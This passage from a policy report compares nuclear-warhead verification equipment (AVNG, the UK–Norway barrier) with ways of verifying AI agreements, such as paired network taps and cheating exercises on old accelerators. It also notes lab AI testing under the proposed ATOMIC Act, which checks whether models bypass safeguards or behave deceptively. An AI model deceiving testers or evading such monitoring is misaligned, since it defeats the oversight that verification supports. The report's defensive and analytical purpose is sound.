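The equipment for the initiative was the AVNG ("attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays"). Experts from all three parties began meeting in December 1997 and wrote its specifications together. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes two earlier American prototypes. The Americans demonstrated one at Los Alamos in June 1999. They had deliberately mixed different solutions in it, from ordinary IAEA software on a desktop computer to a stripped-down custom machine, so that the group could debate them. The other was the system that Russian officials saw demonstrated at Los Alamos in August 2000.

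Both prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. The barrier hid diagnostic data from the engineers as well as the inspectors, so the engineers lost a lot of time looking for causes. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host see error codes, through a one-way connection that would assure the inspector that the host wasn't sending commands back. Designers of AI monitoring equipment should expect the same trouble, since a device is hard to repair when it reveals almost no data.

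The United States then paid VNIIEF, the Russian weapons institute at Sarov, to build the AVNG. *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) summarises the project but does not give its price. The Russian engineers relied more on software to control the flow of information than the Americans had, and put the detectors in a shielded room instead of shielded boxes. The barriers were otherwise similar. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, thinks the similarity came more from both countries protecting the same secrets than from their working together.

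As in the American system, the part that took the measurements had no information about whether it was being used in a test or a real inspection. One computer controlled the AVNG and had the information about what type of container was inside, while another did the measuring. Data could pass only from the measuring computer to the controlling one. VNIIEF assembled the custom electronics from a commercial series of modules, each with one well-defined function, so that an inspector could work out what every part was for.

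Luke, who worked on the project at Lawrence Livermore, says that the experts met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly conference calls and emailed each other freely. He still thinks they should have communicated more. The work also took too long, and many people left the project before it was finished, which delayed it further. Luke partly blames budgets and policymakers. More than 11 years passed between the first meeting of experts and the demonstration of the finished AVNG in June 2009. The initiative it was meant to serve had ended almost seven years earlier.

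### Three days at Sarov

While the AVNG was working in a secure area of the institute, the American observers sat in a conference room outside that area with a telephone. Russian operators filmed each morning's measurements, and the Americans watched the film in the afternoon with Russian experts on hand to answer questions.

Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010) explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* how the observers satisfied themselves that the film was genuine. Each morning they handed over an object nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's film. They telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which plutonium sample to measure next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container, which failed, as it should have.

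The samples were made in Russia and had certified masses and compositions. A Russian institute had measured them beforehand, and American specialists had rechecked its data. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010) report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the AVNG showed the right lights every time. The table lists the correct answers for the items the AVNG measured. The ratio is that of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.

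| Item | Times measured | Contains plutonium | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.5 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.25 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Imitation with californium and europium | 1 | No | No | No |

The operators also opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. Each time, the machine shut down as designed.

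Seven correct measurements were an impressive result for two nuclear adversaries, but they do not establish a low error rate. An instrument that was wrong 35% of the time would get seven in a row right about one time in 20. One sample had 2 kg of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds, and would have been the hardest test, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list a measurement of it. Only one of the seven measurements took place in secure mode, on a test sample whose identifying groove the operators had filled in.

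The baggage tag and the waving showed that the film was recent and that the operators were responding to requests, but not that the detectors controlled the lights. To judge whether they did, the Americans relied on their knowledge of the design and on the machine's correct results for known samples, which Luke concedes is not the ideal way to authenticate the machine.

Cooperative design, as described by MacArthur, Langner and colleagues (2010) in *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, would have been the stronger method. Both sides agree on a design and each builds its own copy. The host certifies its copy, the inspector authenticates the other, and the two sides then show that the copies are still equivalent. MacArthur and colleagues describe the AVNG as only partly cooperative. The Americans helped to specify it and followed its construction, but the machine was Russian. They also doubt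 that the method would work well with more than two parties, because joint development with even one other country is already extremely difficult.

### The British–Norwegian barrier

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, calls their work the first attempt by a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state to collaborate in this field. Britain's AWE worked with Norwegian research institutes and the Norwegian radiation protection authority. Norway had promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and Britain had promised not to help other states acquire them, so the two teams could not discuss anything useful to a weapon designer. The AVNG's designers didn't have this problem, because the Americans and Russians already knew how to build warheads.

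They dealt with this by first using cobalt-60, a common radioactive material, in place of plutonium. According to the UK Government, this let the participants discuss every technical problem freely. The barrier is light, runs on a battery and uses standard commercial components. It measures gamma rays to check whether an item contains plutonium with more than an agreed proportion of plutonium-239. It does not measure mass, so it checks less than the AVNG, but its design is more open. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, mention that a detailed description of its algorithm has been published, so specialists outside the two governments can look for mistakes in it.

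In autumn 2012 the partners tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors watching. The samples weighed hundreds of grams and varied in composition. The partners then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and, in 2014, tested the new version on internationally recognised plutonium standards. They used the results to estimate how often the barrier would give a wrong answer in a laboratory. They were less sure how to interpret a red or green light when the item was unknown and the building belonged to someone else. Norwegian researchers kept working on the method, and *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) applied it to used reactor fuel.

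An exercise at an AWE site in December 2010 showed that a trusted instrument may achieve little by itself. Norway played the inspectors and had to plan how to use a radiation detector with an information barrier. The British hosts would not provide plans of the building or discuss how the warhead container was made. The Norwegians therefore couldn't tell whether the hosts could fake a reading, and they never found a suitable inspection strategy. An inspector in a data centre would have the same problem if they installed a working network tap on one cable but had not seen the wiring plan and didn't know about the other cables.

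Britain's motives for this work were partly domestic. In March 2007, more than a quarter of the governing Labour Party's MPs voted against keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, thinks a significant motive for the research, though not the only one, was that it let ministers show sceptical colleagues some progress on disarmament. He also points out that Britain had made large cuts to its arsenal without letting anyone verify them, even though the cuts were an obvious opportunity to use the research.

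A government could likewise use joint work on AI verification to look responsible while avoiding any commitment. The research would still be useful, but it would not be a sign that an agreement is near.

### Larger partnerships

Britain's separate collaborations with the United States, Norway and Sweden grew into the four-nation Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which held the LETTERPRESS exercise in 2017. In March 2015, the United States started a larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which includes states with and without nuclear weapons and divides its work among working groups. Plant says Britain has taken a leading role in it.

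Neither organisation has yet had to get two hostile governments to accept the same machine. If MacArthur and colleagues are right about the difficulty of adding parties, a large group is poorly suited to designing one. Such groups are better suited to reviewing a design and practising with it. That role matters for AI because most members of an agreement would have little advanced hardware of their own and would want some assurance that the United States and China had not quietly agreed to overlook each other's violations. Taking part in tests would give them some.

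### Exchanges with China and Russia

American and Chinese weapons laboratories held an arms-control exchange from 1994 until 1999, when it collapsed amid allegations of Chinese espionage. Security guidelines agreed in advance set out what the scientists could discuss. They worked on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on methods of verifying disarmament, and they shared procedures and general techniques but not weapon designs.

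The exchange between Chinese and American laboratories is reasonable evidence that they can work together on monitoring equipment, but not that they have ever both trusted a device to measure a warhead. Some later summaries say that the two countries jointly developed information barriers for warheads, which would be a valuable precedent for AI because their agreement would matter most. But there appear to be no specifications, test results or photographs of an American–Chinese barrier like those that exist for the AVNG.

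Britain has also tried to work with China. Plant reports that the two countries held at least one technical meeting on verification in 2014. They have published too little about it to show whether it led to anything.

The United States and Russia had a parallel programme, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, from 1994 to 2005. Its scientists worked on preventing accidents, theft and unauthorised launches. Such cooperation is easier to justify at home than help with verification, because each country is safer if the other's warheads can't be stolen or set off by accident, even if neither disarms. The scientists could explain the principle of a safety measure without revealing the design of the weapon it protected.

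The United States and China also share an interest in protecting AI models from thieves and terrorists. Their engineers could, for example, compare methods of detecting a break-in to a server, and some of what they learned would also help inspectors. They would have to be careful, because an enclosure that protects Chinese models from criminals also protects them from American spies, and vice versa, so each government might prefer the other's enclosures to stay slightly less secure than its own.

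### A joint project for AI hardware

A sensible first device for the United States and China to develop together is the network tap that records hashes of the traffic leaving a group of accelerators. Its task is narrow, like the AVNG's, and it would be useful under many different rules. The project could proceed as follows:

1. Engineers from both countries write a specification for a tap that copies the traffic on one optical cable, cuts it into chunks of one megabyte and sends out a SHA-256 hash of each chunk. The tap has no settings and accepts no software updates.
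2. They publish the circuit, the board layout and a set of test inputs with the correct hashes, and pay outsiders to find flaws.
3. Each country makes 40 taps in its own factories, using its own design tools.
4. Each country picks 20 of the other's taps at random. It takes ten apart and uses the other ten for tests.
5. The engineers install taps in pairs, one from each country, on the same cable, and compare their hashes.
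6. Teams from both countries take turns trying to cheat the taps in a small data centre with old accelerators.

Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser (2021) argue in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* that equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads should use a common set of parts that many people have tested intensively. Most prototypes have had unique hardware and software, so trust in each new one has to be built from scratch. If a published tap design became a standard, AI inspections would also have a common part that many people had tested.

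The third step is practical for a slow cable, because both countries can make the 350 nm chips that it needs.

Taking the taps apart mainly protects against spying, for example by a hidden transmitter. It is not very reliable by itself. If one country has altered four of its 40 taps and the other country takes ten apart, there is a 30% chance that it will miss all four. The parties would still need shielding and control over everything that leaves the building.

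Comparing the taps in pairs protects against false records much better than it would have for the AVNG. The AVNG's three lamps can show only eight patterns, so a faulty machine might well match a good one by luck, but two different chunks of data have practically no chance of producing the same SHA-256 hash. A cable carrying a billion bits per second can transmit 10.8 terabytes a day, which gives 10.8 million pairs of hashes to compare at one hash per megabyte. If a tap left out or changed even one chunk, its hashes would immediately fail to match its partner's, unless both countries had built their taps to falsify the record in the same way.

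The comparison might be too sensitive, though. If each tap misreads one bit in a trillion, it would misread about 86 bits a day on a full cable, and each error would spoil a hash. The two taps together would produce about 170 disagreements a day even if nobody cheated. Network packets carry a short check code that reveals most such errors, so the specification could require a tap to flag them. The problem is small, but it is easier to fix during a joint test than after one government has accused the other of a violation.

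### Exercises on old accelerators

Old accelerators could serve the same purpose as cobalt-60 did for Britain and Norway. If the accelerators run a model that anybody can download, neither country has secrets to protect, and the engineers can open all the equipment and discuss every result. The hardware is also affordable, since eight servers with eight accelerators each would cost less than $2 million even at $30,000 per accelerator, and used ones should be cheaper.

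In each round, one team would act as host and secretly decide whether to cheat. It might cheat by loading a different model, running an undeclared job at night or moving a cable. The other team would inspect, and then the teams would compare notes and swap roles. The host should be free to refuse requests, as the British were in 2010, because inspectors who have practised only with cooperative hosts will not know how to handle a refusal.

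Verification equipment for AI hardware is far easier to test than equipment for nuclear weapons, where each new sample means making, certifying and shipping plutonium. About 3,000 checks without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000. An automated system running one check a minute could finish in 50 hours. The result would cover only the kinds of cheating that the testers thought of, so the exercises should also reward teams for inventing new ones.

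Eventually the parties would have to move to current hardware. The British and Norwegians had to revise their analysis after trying it on real plutonium. Similarly, a tap that works with old accelerators might fail with new ones, which exchange data faster and run different software. An intermediate stage with current accelerators and a public model would reveal many of these problems before anything secret was in the building.

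The project would also have to move much faster than the AVNG project did. Accelerators become outdated within a few years, so a device designed around a particular chip would be obsolete long before an 11-year project finished. A tap on a standard network cable should stay usable longer.

### Joint development or separate prototypes

Countries develop equipment more quickly when they work separately. The Americans demonstrated their first prototype 18 months after the experts' first meeting and another one 14 months after that, whereas the AVNG took until 2009. A country working alone doesn't have to negotiate over each component or wait for a foreign ministry to approve a visit.

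Although the August 2000 system was an American prototype, its information barrier followed a design approach developed with Russian delegations, according to *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System*. Discussing the requirements jointly and then building separately may therefore be a good compromise, because it gives the other side a say in the design before anyone has spent years on it.

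Joint development helps the inspecting side understand the equipment. Thron and colleagues report that the American observers at Sarov recognised all the AVNG's components and knew how it was supposed to operate, which made the demonstration much easier to follow. People in both countries also get to know each other through the work and can sort out a misunderstanding by telephone. However, an engineer who has helped to design a device knows its weaknesses, and a government planning to cheat would want that knowledge. Publishing the design reduces that government's advantage, since other people can then find the weaknesses too.

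After his experience with the AVNG, Luke recommends that each country work mostly alone until the terms of an agreement are clear, and only then start designing equipment together. He considers general research into "advanced information barriers" a waste of resources because a barrier has to suit particular secrets and measurements. No AI agreement exists yet, so his argument seems to rule out the joint project described above.

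Only part of the equipment depends on what the states agree to restrict. The software that decides whether a workload broke a rule can't be finished until there is a rule. But a network tap, which records hashes of all the data passing through a cable, would work the same way under a limit on training or a ban on certain models. The states could develop the tap now and finish the software after they agree on a rule.

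Cankaya objects on different grounds, arguing that rival states do not need chips they both trust and that researchers should largely stop trying to make them. In his isolated room, each side relies on its own computers instead. The paired taps follow the same principle. His argument has considerable merit, because the AVNG took a long time to develop and an AI accelerator is much more complicated.

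But Cankaya's approach still requires considerable joint development. Both sides have to accept the optical parts and enclosures, and their engineers have to agree in detail on how to carry out each calculation, so that different computers give identical answers. The parties also need a procedure for disagreements, or the first mismatch will turn into an argument about whose computer is at fault. In six years of talks, the parties to the Trilateral Initiative never agreed on a procedure for a failed measurement. Nobody has built the complete system, so its hidden costs are unknown, while the AVNG's are at least familiar.

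Shea suggested reviving the Trilateral Initiative either as a further study or as a set of real agreements, which the states could phase in. He thought a study would attract more support because it committed nobody to anything, but might become a "perpetual experiment". An AI project could guard against this by naming at the outset the first two data centres to receive the equipment, one in each country, and a date for installing it. This would not guarantee installation, since the Americans and Russians had already chosen their storage sites when their governments lost interest.

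## What the laboratories now do on AI, and what they do on AI verification

A joint project on network taps would need experts in both treaty inspections and AI hardware, and the American weapons laboratories employ both. Their publicly known work includes using AI for science and weapons, testing AI models for dangers and studying AI hardware. They show little public sign of working on how to verify agreements about AI, where their experience with seals and barriers would matter most.

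### AI for science and weapons work

An executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department oversees. The plan, according to ExecutiveGov, is to connect leading supercomputers, AI systems, experimental facilities and scientific datasets, and to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The department has set 26 challenges for the mission. One project is turning 80 years of nuclear research data into a searchable database, according to ExchangeMonitor.

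Companies and universities take part in the mission through a consortium with working groups and annual meetings, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE launches Genesis consortium* (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, plans to combine the mission's shared AI infrastructure with research challenges drawn from its own work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026). Kevin Dixon, who directs Sandia's Applied Information Sciences Center, leads that laboratory's share, but the Albuquerque Journal gives no funding figure.

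The laboratories' archives are a large part of their appeal. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the laboratories hold decades of scientific data, much of it still raw, which could be used to train AI models once organised.

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have already trained one prototype language model on data that they can't easily share with each other. They did it because commercial models often answer questions about the NNSA's work badly. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes the method, called federated learning:

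1. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data.
2. It sends out the updated weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The data stay at the laboratory.
3. Software averages the three sets of weights to form a single model.
4. Each laboratory starts the next round of training from the average.

Sharing a model's weights rather than its training data resembles using an information barrier, but weights reveal far more than the barrier's green lamp does. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, each laboratory would send out 16 billion bits per round. The team is still studying how to stop the model from memorising the data.

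The method also depends on honest participants. If the laboratories submit the values *a*, *b* and *c* for one weight, the new value is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3. A participant that knows *a* and *b* and wants the result to be *v* can submit

*c* = 3*v* − *a* − *b*

If the others submit 0.2 and 0.4, it can make the average 1.0 by submitting 2.4. The others might notice the odd number, but a careful cheat would make small changes to many weights instead. Three laboratories that work for the same agency have little reason to worry about this, but rival states would have to confirm that each set of weights came from the declared training, for example by rerunning samples of that training in Cankaya's isolated room.

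Even these three laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding on how to manage the data and transfer the weights. Two rival governments would need a much more elaborate agreement.

Sandia also uses AI for more ordinary purposes. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing* lists a chat tool that staff have used since May 2024, a search tool for auditors and an airport security demonstration. The item closest to an inspector's needs may be griDNA, which looks for cyberattacks and equipment failures in electricity grids and similar networks. It analyses data from computers and physical equipment together and warns of abnormal behaviour. An inspector would want software that detects when a data centre's power use doesn't fit its declared work. But griDNA is for owners who want to find problems in their own systems, and a host who was cheating might feed it false readings.

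The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* adds up the NNSA's spending on AI, including purchases of commercial AI tools.

| NNSA programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons activities | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| Nonproliferation | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| Naval reactors | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Total | 175.6 | 282.6 | 224.7 |

Weapons activities would receive about 72% of the 2027 total and nonproliferation about 23%. Verification research fits more naturally in the nonproliferation budget, where AI spending has grown slowly.

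### Testing AI models for dangers

Anyone testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon has to know which answers would help. Much of that knowledge is secret, so AI companies need the government for this work. The NNSA and the AI company Anthropic have worked together on a tool that flags when an AI system gives out nuclear knowledge someone could misuse, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool*.

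The laboratories also carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* says that the Department of Energy's experimental computers can hold sensitive data and are powerful enough to run large models. Other government agencies also use them for tests that cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would turn the laboratories' nuclear-risk tests of AI models into a permanent programme. The laboratories would check whether advanced models produce sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards or behave deceptively. The aim is to find nuclear risks before they become security incidents, according to Jacobs' office (*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). The bill would have the NNSA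 set up the programme (U.S. Congress, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, 2026).

Outside the Energy Department, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for national security risks. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government testers can examine models before and after release, and in classified facilities if necessary. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone removed its protections.

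If an international agreement required every powerful model to pass a safety test, the laboratories could use this experience to write and run the nuclear part of the test. But a host could cheat by submitting a safe model for testing and running a different one in its data centre. To rule that out, inspectors would have to compare the hashes of the two models.

### AI hardware and its security

Seven national laboratories have computers set aside for AI research, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. The department lists chips from eight makers, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras. Sandia has a board with 48 SpiNNaker2 chips, whose design imitates neurons to save energy. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have also worked with Cerebras on molecular simulations that Sandia says ran 750 times faster than on today's largest supercomputers.

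Most of this research aims to make computers faster or more efficient, whereas inspectors need evidence of what a chip has computed. Some of the laboratories' security research comes closer to meeting that need. Sandia's pairing of a trusted processor with a fast commercial one is an example. The department also uses its test computers to study privacy-enhancing technologies, which process data while keeping it confidential. It planned to evaluate these methods with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.

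The test computers would be useful for the exercises proposed earlier with old accelerators. Engineers could test whether two clusters with different chips give the same answer when they run the same calculation, and work out how large a rounding difference the rules should allow. The department keeps separate systems for open, restricted and classified work, so foreign engineers could in principle use an open system without approaching a classified one.

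### Verifying agreements about AI

General web searches on 4 December 2026 found no public programme at an American national laboratory for verifying agreements about AI. The searches did not cover the laboratories' own publication records or OSTI, the Energy Department's archive, whose collections together make more than three million research documents public. They could therefore have missed a single paper or a set of workshop slides. Classified work would not appear in any of these sources.

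The result is fairly good evidence that there is no large public programme, because Sandia publicises its staff chat tool and would probably publicise a programme on AI treaties as well. It is weak evidence that there are no small studies, because a $500,000 project would be about 1% of the NNSA's requested nonproliferation spending on AI and would not be visible in the total.

The laboratories research ways to use AI to check nuclear commitments, which is easy to confuse with checking commitments about AI. The Department of Energy suggests in its 2027 nonproliferation budget request that AI could improve the country's ability to detect and respond to the spread of nuclear weapons. Sandia's 2023 machine-learning barrier was one such project. This work gives staff practice with AI but doesn't teach them how to find an undeclared training run.

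The best-known papers on AI verification come from other institutions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include three researchers from RAND (an American research organisation), one from the University of Bristol and one from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Cankaya wrote his June 2026 draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly to learn where researchers agree or disagree about goals, likely attacks and technical methods. A Sandia engineer who has spent years trying to defeat enclosures would be well placed to respond to the draft, and doing so would hardly require a new programme.

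The AI side has also held workshops. In August 2024, researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy met to discuss ways of building verification into chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Laboratory staff could have contributed to such a meeting, since hardware security is one of the laboratories' strengths, but their attendance would have shown only that individuals were interested.

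A few people have moved between the relevant fields. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, has taken a policy role at Sandia. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he discusses AI in nuclear command systems with Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department before turning to chips. Vaddi was speaking for himself. His role gives Sandia someone who understands both the diplomacy and some of the problems AI would bring, though it does not mean that the laboratory has a project on AI agreements.

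### Britain, Norway and the IAEA

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has helped to demonstrate one method of verification. According to an article in Lawfare, the institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to show how several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from each of them, without revealing the data to one another.

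The article argues that code has an advantage over a human inspector because the parties can examine every byte to make sure that the program stores and transmits only what the task requires. A person who walks through a data centre may remember anything they see.

Brookhaven's CIVET applied the same principle, but on a circuit board simple enough to inspect. A host that controls the computer could show the inspector one program and run another. A company and a friendly government may accept that risk, but two rival states probably won't. The institute's software and the weapons laboratories' hardware would therefore complement each other.

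Staff at another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund ambitious research, have contributed to the design of verification hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version of the flexHEG proposal. Two of its four authors, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, were affiliated with ARIA. Their affiliation shows that people at the agency took the idea seriously, but does not by itself establish that ARIA was paying for a programme.

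The searches of 4 December did not cover work at AWE, in Norway or at the IAEA, or other projects at ARIA and the AI Security Institute, so it is unclear whether the organisations that built the British–Norwegian barrier have looked at AI. They would be good candidates for such work because they have experience designing equipment with a partner from whom some information had to be withheld.

### Bringing the two fields together

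Several organisations have tried to introduce nuclear specialists to people who work on AI. On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a "translation problem" in which policymakers often know too little about AI models to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave there.

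The report suggests regular channels through which the government, AI developers, the military, outside experts and the national laboratories could exchange incident reports, hold technical briefings and test systems together. The suggestions mostly concern AI inside nuclear systems, so the laboratories would be helping to make those systems safe. The participants doubted that anyone could build an AI equivalent of the whole nuclear nonproliferation regime, but several thought small agreements and regular expert meetings were a plausible start.

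In April 2026 about 60 arms-control professionals, young researchers and students spent two days working with data on past agreements. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), one product of the event, considers how to measure the intensity of verification and what AI governance could learn from it. A common measure would make it easier to compare a regime of frequent but shallow visits with one of rare but thorough visits. Somebody would still have to test the equipment to find out whether either regime would catch cheating at a data centre.

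The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, runs an "accelerator" that teaches mid-career national security professionals about AI through practical work. Its first group spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy considers it urgent for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn to understand each other. The course could help officials ask better questions about verification, but a week with AI companies won't give them the technical skills to design verification tools such as seals.

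Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange". They think AI researchers are doing badly needed technical work but could learn from the nuclear field how to turn it into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions. In their view, the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, at home and abroad. They still advise specialists to assemble technical advisers and prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely.

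An exchange would be most useful if it included both people who have built and attacked inspection equipment and people who have negotiated treaties. They could spend a few days looking for ways to cheat an existing design, such as Cankaya's isolated room. AI engineers could then explain which proposed fixes would stop the accelerators from working properly. This would cost much less than building the equipment and finding the same faults afterwards.

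The participants would also have to meet often. The AVNG experts at first met twice a year. At that pace, participants in an AI exchange would meet only five to eight times in the 2.7 to 3.9 years that a superseded accelerator stays competitive. Monthly calls and a shared test site would suit the subject better than a conference every six months.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announced another project in November 2026. The institute, part of the University of Pennsylvania, will look for cooperative measures on AI and nuclear weapons that the United States, China and other nuclear powers might accept. It thinks agreements on AI in the nuclear field may have better prospects than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. They may be easier to reach politically, but rules about AI inside nuclear command systems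 would be among the hardest to check, since a government is very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors examine those systems.

### Official demand for verification tools

As of 4 December 2026, no government was known to have publicly asked the laboratories for tools to verify an AI agreement. The Department of Energy (2025) told Congress in its 2026 budget request that the NNSA's nonproliferation programmes have the task of verifying international agreements. But that task is part of their work against weapons of mass destruction, and nobody appears to have extended it to AI.

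Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. Amodo argues that verification technology would let the United States and China slow down together without relying on naive trust. The government could respond by funding the weapons laboratories, but it could also turn to universities or private firms.

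The White House accord of September 2026 between the Trump administration and six technology companies instead calls for each company to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Administration representatives met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, CNA (2026) reported. The companies are to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for these controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

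CNA's account mentions no role for the national laboratories. Their equipment is also less necessary for the accord than it would be for a treaty, because the companies choose the auditors and invite them in. An auditor who doubts a record can ask an employee to explain it, whereas a foreign inspector would want independent evidence.

One of the controls the companies promised, monitoring whether their models access computer systems in unexpected ways, does overlap with treaty verification. A tap on a data centre's network cables could help by recording connections the company didn't expect. The company would want to read the traffic, while a foreign inspector would receive only hashes of it, but both could use much of the same hardware. If companies bought taps for their own security, a later agreement would be cheaper to verify. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that near-term research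 and government policy can reduce the costs and security worries that make agreements difficult.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. It describes two general approaches: controlling the movement of AI hardware and changing its design. The laboratories' work on custody would help with the first and their work on trusted chips with the second, but the brief does not fund or commission any work.

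Dialogue between the United States and China has so far focused on preventing accidents. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that two experts published before the September 2026 summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes an explicit ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of human control and a military hotline for AI incidents. After the summit, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

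A hotline needs no seals or information barriers, because either government can test it by calling. The proposed bans would need verification, but they cover systems that both countries keep extremely secret. Harack and colleagues expect severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI inside weapons and other sensitive devices. A limit on training in large data centres would suit the laboratories' methods much better, but the experts did not propose one.

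## Sponsors, mission and money

A Sandia engineer who wants to design an enclosure for AI servers needs someone to pay for the hours and an official or manager to agree that the work belongs at the laboratory. No government has publicly asked for tools to verify an AI agreement, so the project would have to fit rules that the US government wrote for other kinds of work.

### What a laboratory may work on

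Sandia and its sister laboratories are federally funded research and development centres. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, such a centre meets a long-term research need that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. It gets unusual access to government and company data, including trade secrets. In return, it must work in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the agency that funds and oversees it.

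These centres may work for anyone other than their sponsor only if the private sector can't supply the work, because the government does not intend them to use their access to compete with private firms. That condition is fairly easy to meet for AI enclosures today. Companies sell small tamper-sensing housings for cryptographic keys, but nobody has built and priced an enclosure for AI servers at scale. The case for using a laboratory would weaken once a company offered such an enclosure.

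Most of the laboratories' money comes directly from the Department of Energy, whose programme offices decide what work they need and pay a laboratory to do it. Outside sponsors pay for the rest, and each laboratory sets aside some money for research it chooses itself. The table uses figures from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

| Laboratory | Costs in 2025 ($ million) | Share for outside sponsors | Internal research ($ million) | Average per internal project |
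|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 4,843 | 29% | 265 | $495,000 |
| Los Alamos | 4,101 | 7% | 227 | $513,000 |
| Lawrence Livermore | 2,986 | 15% | 177 | $716,000 |
| Oak Ridge | 2,127 | 17% | 65 | $301,000 |
| Pacific Northwest | 1,583 | 27% | 47 | $207,000 |
| Savannah River | 356 | 6% | 11 | $148,000 |

Sandia and Pacific Northwest, which have done much of the work on seals and enclosures, depend more on outside sponsors than the other four laboratories in the table. Sandia did $1.4 billion of work for outside sponsors in 2025, so it would already have experience with new sponsors and unusual requests.

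### Internal research

The department calls the internal money Laboratory Directed Research and Development. It comes from a charge on almost everything else the laboratory does, so every sponsor contributes. Congress requires the three weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, to spend between 5% and 7% on it. The general limit is 6%, according to the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development*. Sandia's rate in 2025 was 5.48%, and at 7% it could have spent about $74 million more.

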